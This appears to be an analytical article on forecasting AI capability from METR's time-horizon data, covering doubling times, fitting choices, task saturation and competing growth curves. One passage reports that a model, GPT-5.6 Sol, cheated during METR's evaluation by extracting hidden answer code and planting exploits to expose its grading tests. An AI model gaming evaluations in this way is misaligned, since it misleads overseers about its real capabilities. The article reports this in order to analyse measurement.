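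Resampling also can't reveal a mistake present in every sample. Only five of the 31 tasks in the new collection that take eight hours or more have human timings, and METR estimated the rest. If those estimates tend to be too long or too short, they may distort the apparent acceleration of 2025, as one of METR's main authors concedes in its note on the method's limits.

### METR's doubling times by period

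METR gives separate doubling times for models released since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024, on the old tasks and the new.

| Models released since | Old tasks: doubling time in days (95% interval) | New tasks: doubling time in days (95% interval) | Yearly growth on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9 times |
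| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17 times |

The old-task figure of 195.8 days differs from the 207 days in the original paper because it includes models released after o3. All the new-task figures date from January 2026, before METR corrected a fitting mistake in March.

The two figures since 2019 agree almost exactly, partly because they share data. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks because it would have had to rework the software that lets models use tools. Instead, it reused their old horizons alongside new ones for later models. These three models are the earliest points, so they influence the slope most, much as GPT-4 does in the five-model example.

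Progress since 2023 looks about a fifth faster on the new tasks. METR attributes this to lower horizons for the old models and higher ones for the recent models. Fitting the five models in the example with their old horizons gives a doubling time of 180 days instead of 151. GPT-4, whose horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, accounts for about two-thirds of that change.

The new figure of 130.8 days lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR warns against concluding that the change is only noise. The interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two collections share most of their tasks, so their results should agree much more closely. METR thinks that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the underlying trend on them is slightly different too.

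The statistical method seems to matter less. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates task difficulty, model ability and the trend together, whereas METR fits the horizons first and then the line. On the new data it gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), or 131 days (113 to 155), which is very close to METR's result for the period since 2023. The paper acknowledges that its interval is too narrow because it treats the human times as exact.

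### Where to start the line

Moving the start of the fit from 2019 to 2024 more than halves METR's doubling time, because the later start excludes most of a slow period before GPT-4o and keeps all of the faster period after it. METR puts GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in March 2023, a revised GPT-4 at 3.6 minutes that November, and GPT-4o at about five minutes in May 2024, which is half a doubling in 14 months. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, there were six doublings in 560 days, or one every 93 days.

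The fast stretch may well be real, and a forecaster may have good reason to give it more weight, but forecasters should not choose a starting date because of the slope it produces. A change in the data is a good reason to start at a particular date, and METR's measurements on the new tasks begin in 2023. A change in how developers build models is another good reason. The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so an analyst who believes they changed the pace has grounds to start there. Neither reason supports starting in January 2024, which is simply the beginning of a calendar year. METR presents the figure for that starting date beside the longer trends and gives no interval for it.

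Choosing the starting model after seeing the data can mislead, even with only five models. The doubling time is 151 days if the line starts at GPT-4, 120 if it starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 158 if it starts at o3 and 188 if it starts at GPT-5. Someone looking for acceleration would choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it lies below the line through all five and starting at a low point makes the line steeper. Starting at a high point makes it flatter. An analyst who tries several dates and reports only the most striking one will find a change of pace in almost any noisy series, and the published interval will not account for the other dates tried.

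Kwa and colleagues ran into this problem early in their project. Across nine models from 2023 and 2024, they found that the horizon doubled about every six months, with very wide error bars. Using only the 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months. Instead of choosing between these estimates, they added their very short tasks and extended the line back to 2019. This made the slope much less uncertain, but it also averaged over a period in which the pace may have changed.

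Trends fitted to short periods are also easy to misreport. *METR Time Horizons* concludes that horizons now grow about tenfold a year. It uses a doubling time of about 3.5 months, between four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for those from 2025 alone. But METR's post gives no figure for 2025 alone, and its results of roughly four and three months are for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the labels seem to be a year late. In the example, the horizon doubles every 120 days, or about four months, across the four models from 2025, but four points are too few to show that progress slowed down.

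In the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov goes further and fits only the last six months. After METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, this gave a doubling time of 45.5 days, which would be about 260-fold growth if it held for a year. The newsletter gives METR's updated doubling time since 2023 as 122.6 days, so the new results had shortened that figure by only about eight days.

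Readers can ask whether the analyst chose the fit's starting point before seeing the results, and can refit the line with the start moved one model earlier and one model later. If the doubling time changes a lot, the analyst should report the range.

### Which models to include

A line fitted to every model estimates how fast the typical measured release improves. Small, cheap and specialised models lower the line, and its slope can change just because developers release more of them. The line is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do.

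Fitting the line only to record-setting models addresses the question most forecasters care about. This excludes Claude Opus 4, for example, which scored 101 minutes in May 2025, after o3 had scored 121. The rule is strict for such rough measurements. The METR note says that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best, yet the rule includes only the second. akimakimov mentions a newer model that would be left out because it scored 390 minutes to GPT-5.2's 394.

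The rule does little harm here. Adding Claude Opus 4 to the five-model example lengthens the doubling time by only a day or two, whereas dropping GPT-4 shortens it by 31 days. The rule also favors overestimates, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measured horizon is too high. This would not affect the slope if the overestimates stayed about equally large, but METR's errors have grown as the best models approach the limit of its tasks. The bias then grows too, which makes the trend look faster.

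A record also covers only the models someone has measured. METR says its list of the most capable models is incomplete and skips some releases. It names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 when it discusses the gaps.

Some comparisons use only numbered releases, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. On METR's figures, the horizon grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes between those two, which gives a doubling time of 148 days, close to the result for all five models. The agreement is partly luck, since two points don't show how much models scatter around the line. Developers also choose their models' names, and may save a new number for a release that seems like a big enough advance.

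Another option is to draw straight lines between successive records, read off a value for every day and fit the trend to those values. For the five models, this produces 987 daily values. The doubling time barely changes, to 149 days, but the usual formula now gives a 95% interval of 148 to 150 days, compared with 124 to 193 days from the five real points. All the added precision is false, because the formula treats each day as a new observation. Daily values are fine for plotting the frontier, but an interval should be calculated from the actual measurements.

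The choice of models is less obvious in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). The paper's chart shows the 80% horizons of 32 models from METR's older data, along with a trend line that runs to 2030. According to the supplementary information, O'Neill and colleagues fitted that line to only the ten models with "gpt" in their names. They conclude from it that AI will be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030.

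That rule excludes every Claude model, OpenAI's own o1 and o3, and even GPT-3, which METR tested under the name davinci-002. Five of the ten models are GPT-4, its revisions and GPT-4o, from the slow stretch between March 2023 and May 2024. The next two, GPT-5 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, came out in the same week of August 2025. The fit has no data for the 15 months before that, when reasoning models arrived.

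The slope changes surprisingly little under this treatment. The ten models give a doubling time of about seven months, and O'Neill and colleagues report 6.8 months for all 32, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 7.8. This is probably because the ten include the first and last models in the data, GPT-2 from February 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, so the models in between affect the slope less. The rule would be much riskier over a short period, and it was unnecessary here because the fit to all 32 models was already available.

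The same paper compares the doubling times of 12 AI trends, from computing power to patents, with that of Moore's law. O'Neill and colleagues started with 298 series and kept the 158 in which an exponential curve fitted reasonably well, the quantity was growing and the interval was not too wide. They then dropped some less reliable data and picked the 12 as a representative set. The comparison therefore shows how fast some growing measures of AI have grown, but not how common exponential growth is, because measures that stood still or shrank were excluded.

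## Checking whether the data can support the fit

The fits above treat each time horizon as a known number. For the newest models, that number can depend on a handful of tasks, guesses about how long those tasks take people, and how METR scores the attempts. An analyst can check most of this from published figures before fitting a line.

### How many tasks are hard enough?

METR's January 2026 collection has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. None takes longer than about 30 hours. METR (2026) called the collection nearly saturated in its February progress report, and since May it has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

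Measuring a horizon requires failures as well as successes. As Lee explains, METR places a model's horizon between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't, so a model that solves nearly everything has no upper bound. Suppose the five longest tasks each take exactly 16 hours and the slope is 0.6 per doubling. A model with a true horizon of 16 hours has a 3% chance of solving all five. The chance is 27% if the horizon is 64 hours, 65% if it is 256 hours and 87% if it is 1,024 hours. Solving all five therefore makes a 16-hour horizon unlikely but can hardly distinguish 256 hours from 1,024. If the model solved every task in the collection, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite.

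Claude Opus 4.6 is close enough to this limit that its interval is very lopsided. METR estimates its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than two years of progress at METR's original pace. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the intervals alone can't show which model is better. According to METR's note on the method's limits, comparisons between models are a little more precise than that suggests, because the models' errors are correlated.

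A single task can now change an estimate substantially. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20. Anyone with the data can check this sensitivity by refitting the curve with each task left out in turn.

Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But only five of the 31 tasks have measured human times, compared with six of the original 14. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

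Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026, whose title says capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Its much longer tasks raise the ceiling, but the same two counts apply to them: the number near the level of the best models and the number a person has completed under timed conditions.

### Are the long tasks as long as they look?

Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid human timing, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those tasks. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) calculated that about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR's intervals leave this error out.

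Errors of this size inflate the longest recorded times in particular, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. If ten tasks all take eight hours but their recorded lengths range from four to 16 hours, the ones recorded at 16 hours look the hardest, and a model that solves them gets credit for 16-hour work.

METR estimated in two ways how much errors in the task lengths affect the horizons. Capping every task at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. The other method adds artificial errors to the task lengths, records how much the horizons grow, and extrapolates back to zero error. It cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to seven hours and 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure and cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

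For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the second method did not substantially change the 50% horizon. If that is right, errors in task length raise the estimates for recent models but not for earlier ones, which makes progress look faster than it was.

### What the success curve does to a horizon

METR first estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes. The model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, which suggests a somewhat longer horizon, but it failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures pulled the fitted curve down. That range had only about six tasks, mostly cybersecurity exercises. A different mix of subjects at the same length could have given a noticeably different horizon.

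Some critics go further and argue that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend by itself. A METR researcher has replied that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and give a similar trend. This is to be expected, because each model goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing over some range of task lengths. The 50% horizon is near the middle of that range, and most sensible curves put the middle in about the same place.

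The reply is convincing for the long-run trend but less so for the latest models, where few tasks lie beyond the middle of the range. METR tested 11 alternatives on Opus 4.6, including simple rolling averages. The resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Across recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. A logistic curve still best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks, but with the same slope for every model. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of their 12 measures.

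The slope matters because a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of five hours if the slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, and almost seven hours if the slope is 0.5. Failing easy tasks can therefore lengthen a model's horizon. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make the fitted slope flatter. When METR changed the record of Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

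METR's correction of March 2026 involved the same effect. Its software had penalized steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. This moved the 50% point to a longer task for strong models, because most of the tasks are shorter than their horizons, and to a shorter task for weak models, because most of the tasks are longer than theirs. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Becker's 14 and a half hours for Opus 4.6 looks like the uncorrected figure, since 12 hours is 17% lower.

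The mistake raised the estimated horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so it also made the trend slightly too steep. If we reduce Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and leave GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time between them rises from 151 to 159 days. The same 20% matters more when judging a single model, because it is about a third of a doubling.

### Changing the tasks and the scoring

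About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could train on them, deliberately or not. Leaving out these tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, the collection of long research-engineering problems. On each of four of these problems, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so its success is probably genuine. But a general measure of software skill should not depend so heavily on four problems of one kind.

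The software that connects a model to its tools can also change the result. On the same tasks, METR measured a horizon of 94 minutes for o3 and 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its old system, and 78 and 164 minutes with the replacement. The gap between the two models grew from 0.4 doublings to 1.1, although neither model had changed. All the new figures lie within the old intervals, and METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to the new system. Still, an analyst comparing two models should make sure they ran on the same system.

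The most extreme case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

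| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model level with Opus 4.6. On a chart that used the highest estimate, it could appear years ahead.

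Each treatment assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it could not have solved the tasks honestly, which probably makes the horizon too short, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved all of them. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR's usual rule of counting them as failures is the most sensible for a public chart because it gives no credit for cheating, but METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

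METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That may be a sound judgment about risk, but an analyst can't use it as evidence that the trend continued, because METR relied partly on the trend to reach it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

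### Are 80% horizons ten times too long?

The updated version of *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* claims that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly an order of magnitude. It puts the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15.

An 80% success rate could apply to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The two definitions give the same 50% horizon but can give very different 80% horizons. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour. Suppose also that half the tasks of any length are as hard for it as average tasks eight times longer, and the other half are as easy as average tasks eight times shorter. With a slope of 2 per doubling, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty that take 37 minutes. To succeed on 80% of all tasks of a given length, it must also succeed on most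 of the hard half, which lowers the length to six and a half minutes.

The shorter figure is more useful, because someone handing work to a model rarely knows in advance which tasks it will find hard. The post assumed that METR was reporting the longer one. In the comments, Thomas Kwa of METR and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curve gives a figure closer to the shorter one. METR fits the curve to attempts at all tasks, easy and hard, so differences in difficulty already flatten it and shorten the 80% horizon. The post's author conceded that METR was not reporting the longer figure, but did not accept that its method gives the shorter one.

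METR's alternative curves can be used to check whether its usual logistic curve overstates time horizons. One of them instead smooths the observed success rates across tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, this gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes (worked back from METR's noise-adjusted results), compared with 70 minutes from the logistic curve. If the logistic figure were ten times too long, the smoothed one should be nearer seven minutes.

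Barry suggested that the discrepancy arises because the post treats METR's task lengths as exact, which makes errors in guessed lengths look like differences in difficulty. A task that takes four hours but is listed at 30 minutes will seem very hard for its length. Barry's model handles the guessed lengths separately, and its 80% horizons for the best models are about twice as long as METR's. METR's later analysis also suggests that errors in task length make the 80% horizons too short, perhaps by about 20%. The 80% figures are uncertain, but the order-of-magnitude claim does not hold up, and the true values may well be longer than METR's.

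Even if the claim were correct, it would change the level of the trend much more than its slope. Under steady exponential growth, the post's forecast for an 80% horizon of one month moves from February 2029 to October 2030.

### Do two indices count as two pieces of evidence?

METR's time horizons and the ECI both rise steadily, and both seem to speed up in 2024. This agreement is weaker confirmation than analysts often assume, because the people who build the tests respond to the same models, which could create the same artefact in both measures.

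METR, too, mostly makes tasks just beyond what current models can do, according to its note. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onward, around the time developers introduced reasoning models. If coding ability improves faster than other abilities and most of the new tests involve coding, an index that combines all the tests will increasingly track coding. Its growth will speed up even if the average growth across all abilities doesn't.

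The length of the tasks could produce a similar bend in METR's chart. Raising a model's reliability on each step from 90% to 95% adds five points to its success rate on one-step tasks, but raises it from 35% to 60% on tasks that need ten steps in a row. Steady improvement could therefore look slow while models are working through METR's 66 very short tasks and faster once they reach the long ones.

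The evidence for these artefacts is mixed. METR found that dropping the very short tasks changes its horizons by less than 10%, so they can't be distorting the recent values much. But Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in other data and found it in time horizons and a group of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a single machine-learning benchmark. One benchmark is too noisy to be conclusive, though WeirdML has the advantage that its mix of subjects didn't change when reasoning models arrived.

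Both measures also use automatic grading, which favours clear-cut tasks, as Naam points out. METR adds in its note that anything a computer can grade can also be used to train a model. Developers train heavily on such tasks, so both measures could rise together while progress on other work is slower. A more independent check needs different tasks and a different way of grading them. In METR's November update, for example, staff scored evaluations that AI models had designed and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful.

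## Choosing between exponential, levelling-off and faster curves

An exponential curve, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, is only one of the curves that fit METR's data closely. Time horizons could also be following an S-shaped curve and soon level off, or a hyperbolic curve and soon accelerate sharply. The choice of curve hardly affects a forecast for next month's model, but it can change a forecast for 2030 from days of work to centuries.

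### Three formulas

The three trends have these formulas:

exponential: h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/D)

S-shaped: h(t) = L / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/D))

hyperbolic: h(t) = A / (t₁ − t)^q

In the S-shaped formula, L is the ceiling and m is the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the power of two in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost the same as the exponential L · 2^((t − m)/D). Long after m, that power is close to zero and h stays near L. In the hyperbolic formula, t₁ is the date when the curve reaches infinity, A scales the curve, and q sets how gradually it builds up.

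An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. On the S-shaped curve, the number of doublings per unit of time is (1/D)(1 − h/L), which falls from the start and reaches half its original value at the midpoint. On a hyperbolic curve with q = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes four months, the one after it takes two, and the horizon becomes infinite after eight months. With q = 3, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before, so if the next doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after about 19 months.

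These descriptions depend on the vertical axis. An analyst who takes logarithms before fitting will call a steady doubling "linear", and a curve they call "exponential" will be a double exponential in hours.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Before its midpoint, an S-shaped trend lies below the exponential it resembles by log₂(1 + 2^((t − m)/D)) doublings.

| Time relative to the midpoint, in early doubling times | Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential, in doublings |
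|---|---|---|
| 5 before | 3% | 0.04 |
| 3 before | 11% | 0.17 |
| 1 before | 33% | 0.58 |
| At the midpoint | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 after | 67% | 1.58 |
| 3 after | 89% | 3.17 |

METR's estimate for a single model is uncertain by about one doubling in either direction, and the gap between the exponential and the levelling-off curve reaches that size only at the midpoint. Several models together would show a bend somewhat sooner. But the analyst has to fit the exponential to the same points, so the fitted line tilts downward and absorbs part of the gap.

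A ceiling nine times higher than today's best horizon would be almost undetectable in the data, but with a doubling time of four months, the trend would reach half that ceiling within a year.

### An S-shaped fit to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that AI progress has already passed the midpoint of an S-shaped curve. They fitted the curve to the horizons of the 15 record-setting models in METR's older data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-shaped curve, but found a midpoint far in the future.

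The loss function, the quantity a fit minimises, probably explains much of this difference. Ge and colleagues minimised the mean squared error in minutes. On METR's older tasks, GPT-4 has a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 137. A curve that doubles GPT-4's horizon is off by 5.4 minutes and adds 29 to the sum of squares, while one that doubles GPT-5's adds 18,769, about 640 times as much. If the fit used the logarithms of the horizons, both errors would count equally. Fitting in minutes therefore comes close to fitting only the last handful of models, whose horizons rose by a fairly even number of minutes per month, as in the middle of an S-curve.

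The earlier models' horizons contradict the levelling-off curve. With a midpoint in June 2025, horizons should have doubled about twice as fast in the early years as they did that June. METR's doubling times show the opposite, with slower growth before 2024 than after. A curve fitted to horizons in minutes can still appear to fit well, because the early horizons are so short that missing them adds little error.

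Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-shaped curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-shaped curve because they fitted it by minimising mean squared error, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the data. The S-shaped curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fair and that they tested their curve only on the data they had fitted it to.

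Their curve implies a ceiling of a few hours. It reaches half the ceiling in June 2025, between o3 in April (94 minutes on the older tasks) and GPT-5 in August (137 minutes). If it passes close to both, the ceiling is between about 3 and 4.5 hours. Given the reported error, the curve can miss any one model by at most 20 minutes, so the ceiling could not be higher than about 5.25 hours.

Later models passed the ceiling almost at once. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit and has a horizon of 289 minutes on the older tasks and 320 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours. METR's estimate falls to seven hours and 38 minutes after adjusting for errors in task length, but that is still well above the ceiling. The bottom of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, is barely above it.

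Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the forecast first in a list of curves that people expected to flatten too soon. The list also includes official projections of solar power, which predicted year after year that growth would level off, while installations kept growing at the same rate. The post accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, and objects only to assuming that this will happen just when someone draws the chart.

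Capabilities may still level off even though new models have passed one predicted ceiling. Someone could refit the curve with those models, get a higher ceiling and a later midpoint, and do so again after the next record. That makes the levelling-off hypothesis hard to refute, but it also makes each fitted midpoint nearly worthless as a forecast. Ge and colleagues claimed less than their critics suggest. They called continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show that the forecasts built on it are fragile. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though its abstract still disclaims any rigorous forecast.

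### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer a second model that is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B is the capability of the base model, R is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both B and R follow S-shaped curves over time, and R counts only for models that developers have trained to reason. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were levelling off just as the first reasoning models arrived, reasoning then became the main source of growth, and progress will stop without another breakthrough of the same size.

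Ge and colleagues tested the shape by replacing the two S-shaped curves with exponentials, which raised the mean squared error from 204 to 2,875. They take this as a sign that S-shaped growth is more plausible. But the exponential version could have reproduced METR's simple trend, which has an error of 340, by making the reasoning term negligible. Its error is about eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the pattern of successes and failures on individual tasks rather than to minimize this error. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about which shape is right.

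They also prove a theorem about a simplified version of the model, in which capability is the product of k S-shaped curves, one for each technology, with evenly spaced midpoints. Each curve grows exponentially until about its midpoint and then stops, so the overall growth rate falls in steps. With three technologies, it is three units, then two, then one, then zero. Because growth can only slow down, this version cannot explain why METR's doubling time became shorter in 2024. The fitted model can, because its reasoning term starts contributing partway through.

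Opus 4.6 is not enough to choose between the two-technology model and METR's exponential, because their forecasts are similar until about July 2026. Testing one against the other requires reliable time horizons for models released after that date, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task collection it used until then.

### A hyperbolic fit and its correction

The same mistake over loss functions has also produced evidence for the opposite conclusion. Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a forum writer fitted hyperbolic curves to METR's data and reported that they fit much better than an exponential. The curve with q = 2 had a total squared error of 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential, and reached infinity in May 2026.

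Another reader checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the raw horizons. With both curves fitted to the raw horizons, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. With both fitted to the logarithms, the hyperbola again did much worse. The first writer accepted the correction and added it to the post.

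The original results already gave a reason to doubt the hyperbola, because the fit kept improving as q rose, all the way to 40, and a hyperbola with a very large q and a distant t₁ is almost an exponential, the shape it was supposed to replace. The writer stopped at q = 3 for reasons borrowed from physics, and because a higher value would leave too much time between the curve reaching month-long tasks and reaching infinity. Each extra unit of q delayed the date of infinity by about six months, from November 2025 at q = 1 to December 2027 at q = 5, so the forecast depended mostly on a number that the writer had picked.

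The date for q = 1 passed in the month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of a little over five hours. The date for q = 2 passed in the month that METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with an interval whose upper end was 55 hours.

Anyone comparing two curves should fit them with the same loss function and score them on the same scale. For horizons, a log scale is usually better, because METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon.

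### Epoch AI's test on later data

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits existing data better, whether or not it forecasts well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting each curve only to the earlier data and measuring how well it predicts the later data.

To illustrate the method with the five-model example, we can fit each curve to four of the models and predict the horizon of the fifth, Claude Opus 4.5. An exponential predicts 294 minutes, and a straight line in minutes predicts 174. METR measured 320, so the exponential is short by 0.12 doublings and the straight line by 0.88.

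Epoch AI applied such tests to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. It compared eight curves, listed here from slowest implied growth to fastest.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning when y is the logarithm of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant doubling time |
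| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a new doubling time, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a date chosen from the data | At most one change of doubling time |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Doubling time shortens slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Doublings per year rise steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Doubling time shortens at an adjustable pace |
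| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Double-exponential growth in hours |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite horizon at a finite date |

Epoch AI first fitted each curve to METR's horizons using only models released up to January 2024. It recorded how far each curve missed the later models, added one more model to the fitting data, and repeated this until the data ran out. It did the same for the ECI, mathematics and WeirdML, starting from June 2024, September 2024 and January 2025 respectively. Epoch AI scored predictions for the next model and for periods of three, six, nine and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to rely mainly on the six-month results, as a compromise between testing real forecasts and having enough data to test them on.

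The reasoning split did best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion held for several ways of choosing the data points. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series for daily data, and treated any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials as a serious rival. Several accelerating curves met that threshold, so the study gives strong evidence that progress sped up but doesn't establish which curve it now follows.

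WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted it best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such tight conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are easy to grade automatically, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

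Epoch AI chose its candidate curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had arrived and mattered. No forecaster in early 2024 could have drawn the winning curve, because nobody had yet released such a model. The test shows that the split describes the past two years well, but not that analysts can foresee the next one.

The study also doesn't rule out a ceiling. None of the eight curves levels off, and even the slowest grows forever at a constant rate. The two curves made of separate lines could have shown a slowdown that had begun by early 2026, but the table of gaps shows that a ceiling a few doublings away would not have appeared.

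The scale could explain part of METR's speed-up, but not all of it. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, and the best models crossed most of that range in 2024, from GPT-4o's horizon of five minutes in May to o1's 40 minutes in December. Some of that jump may have required little improvement in ability. But in the 14 months before GPT-4o, the horizon grew slowly within the same range, where progress should have been easy, and fast growth continued beyond it. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes to Opus 4.5 at 320, the horizon doubled every 113 days.

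An index can also hide a change in the shape of the trend. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes a case in which AI progress is slowing while each new benchmark separates models over a narrower range of ability. The two effects could cancel, leaving a straight line. Item response theory can distinguish them only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness.

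### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used a Bayesian analysis to fit four trends in ability to METR's newer data: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line means exponential growth when measured in hours. The four trends predicted individual task results almost equally well, differing by at most about six points on a standard score for predicting data points left out of the fit.

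Their forecasts differ a great deal. The table gives the average predicted date at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. (The post includes 125 years because of its role in the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.)

| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
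| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

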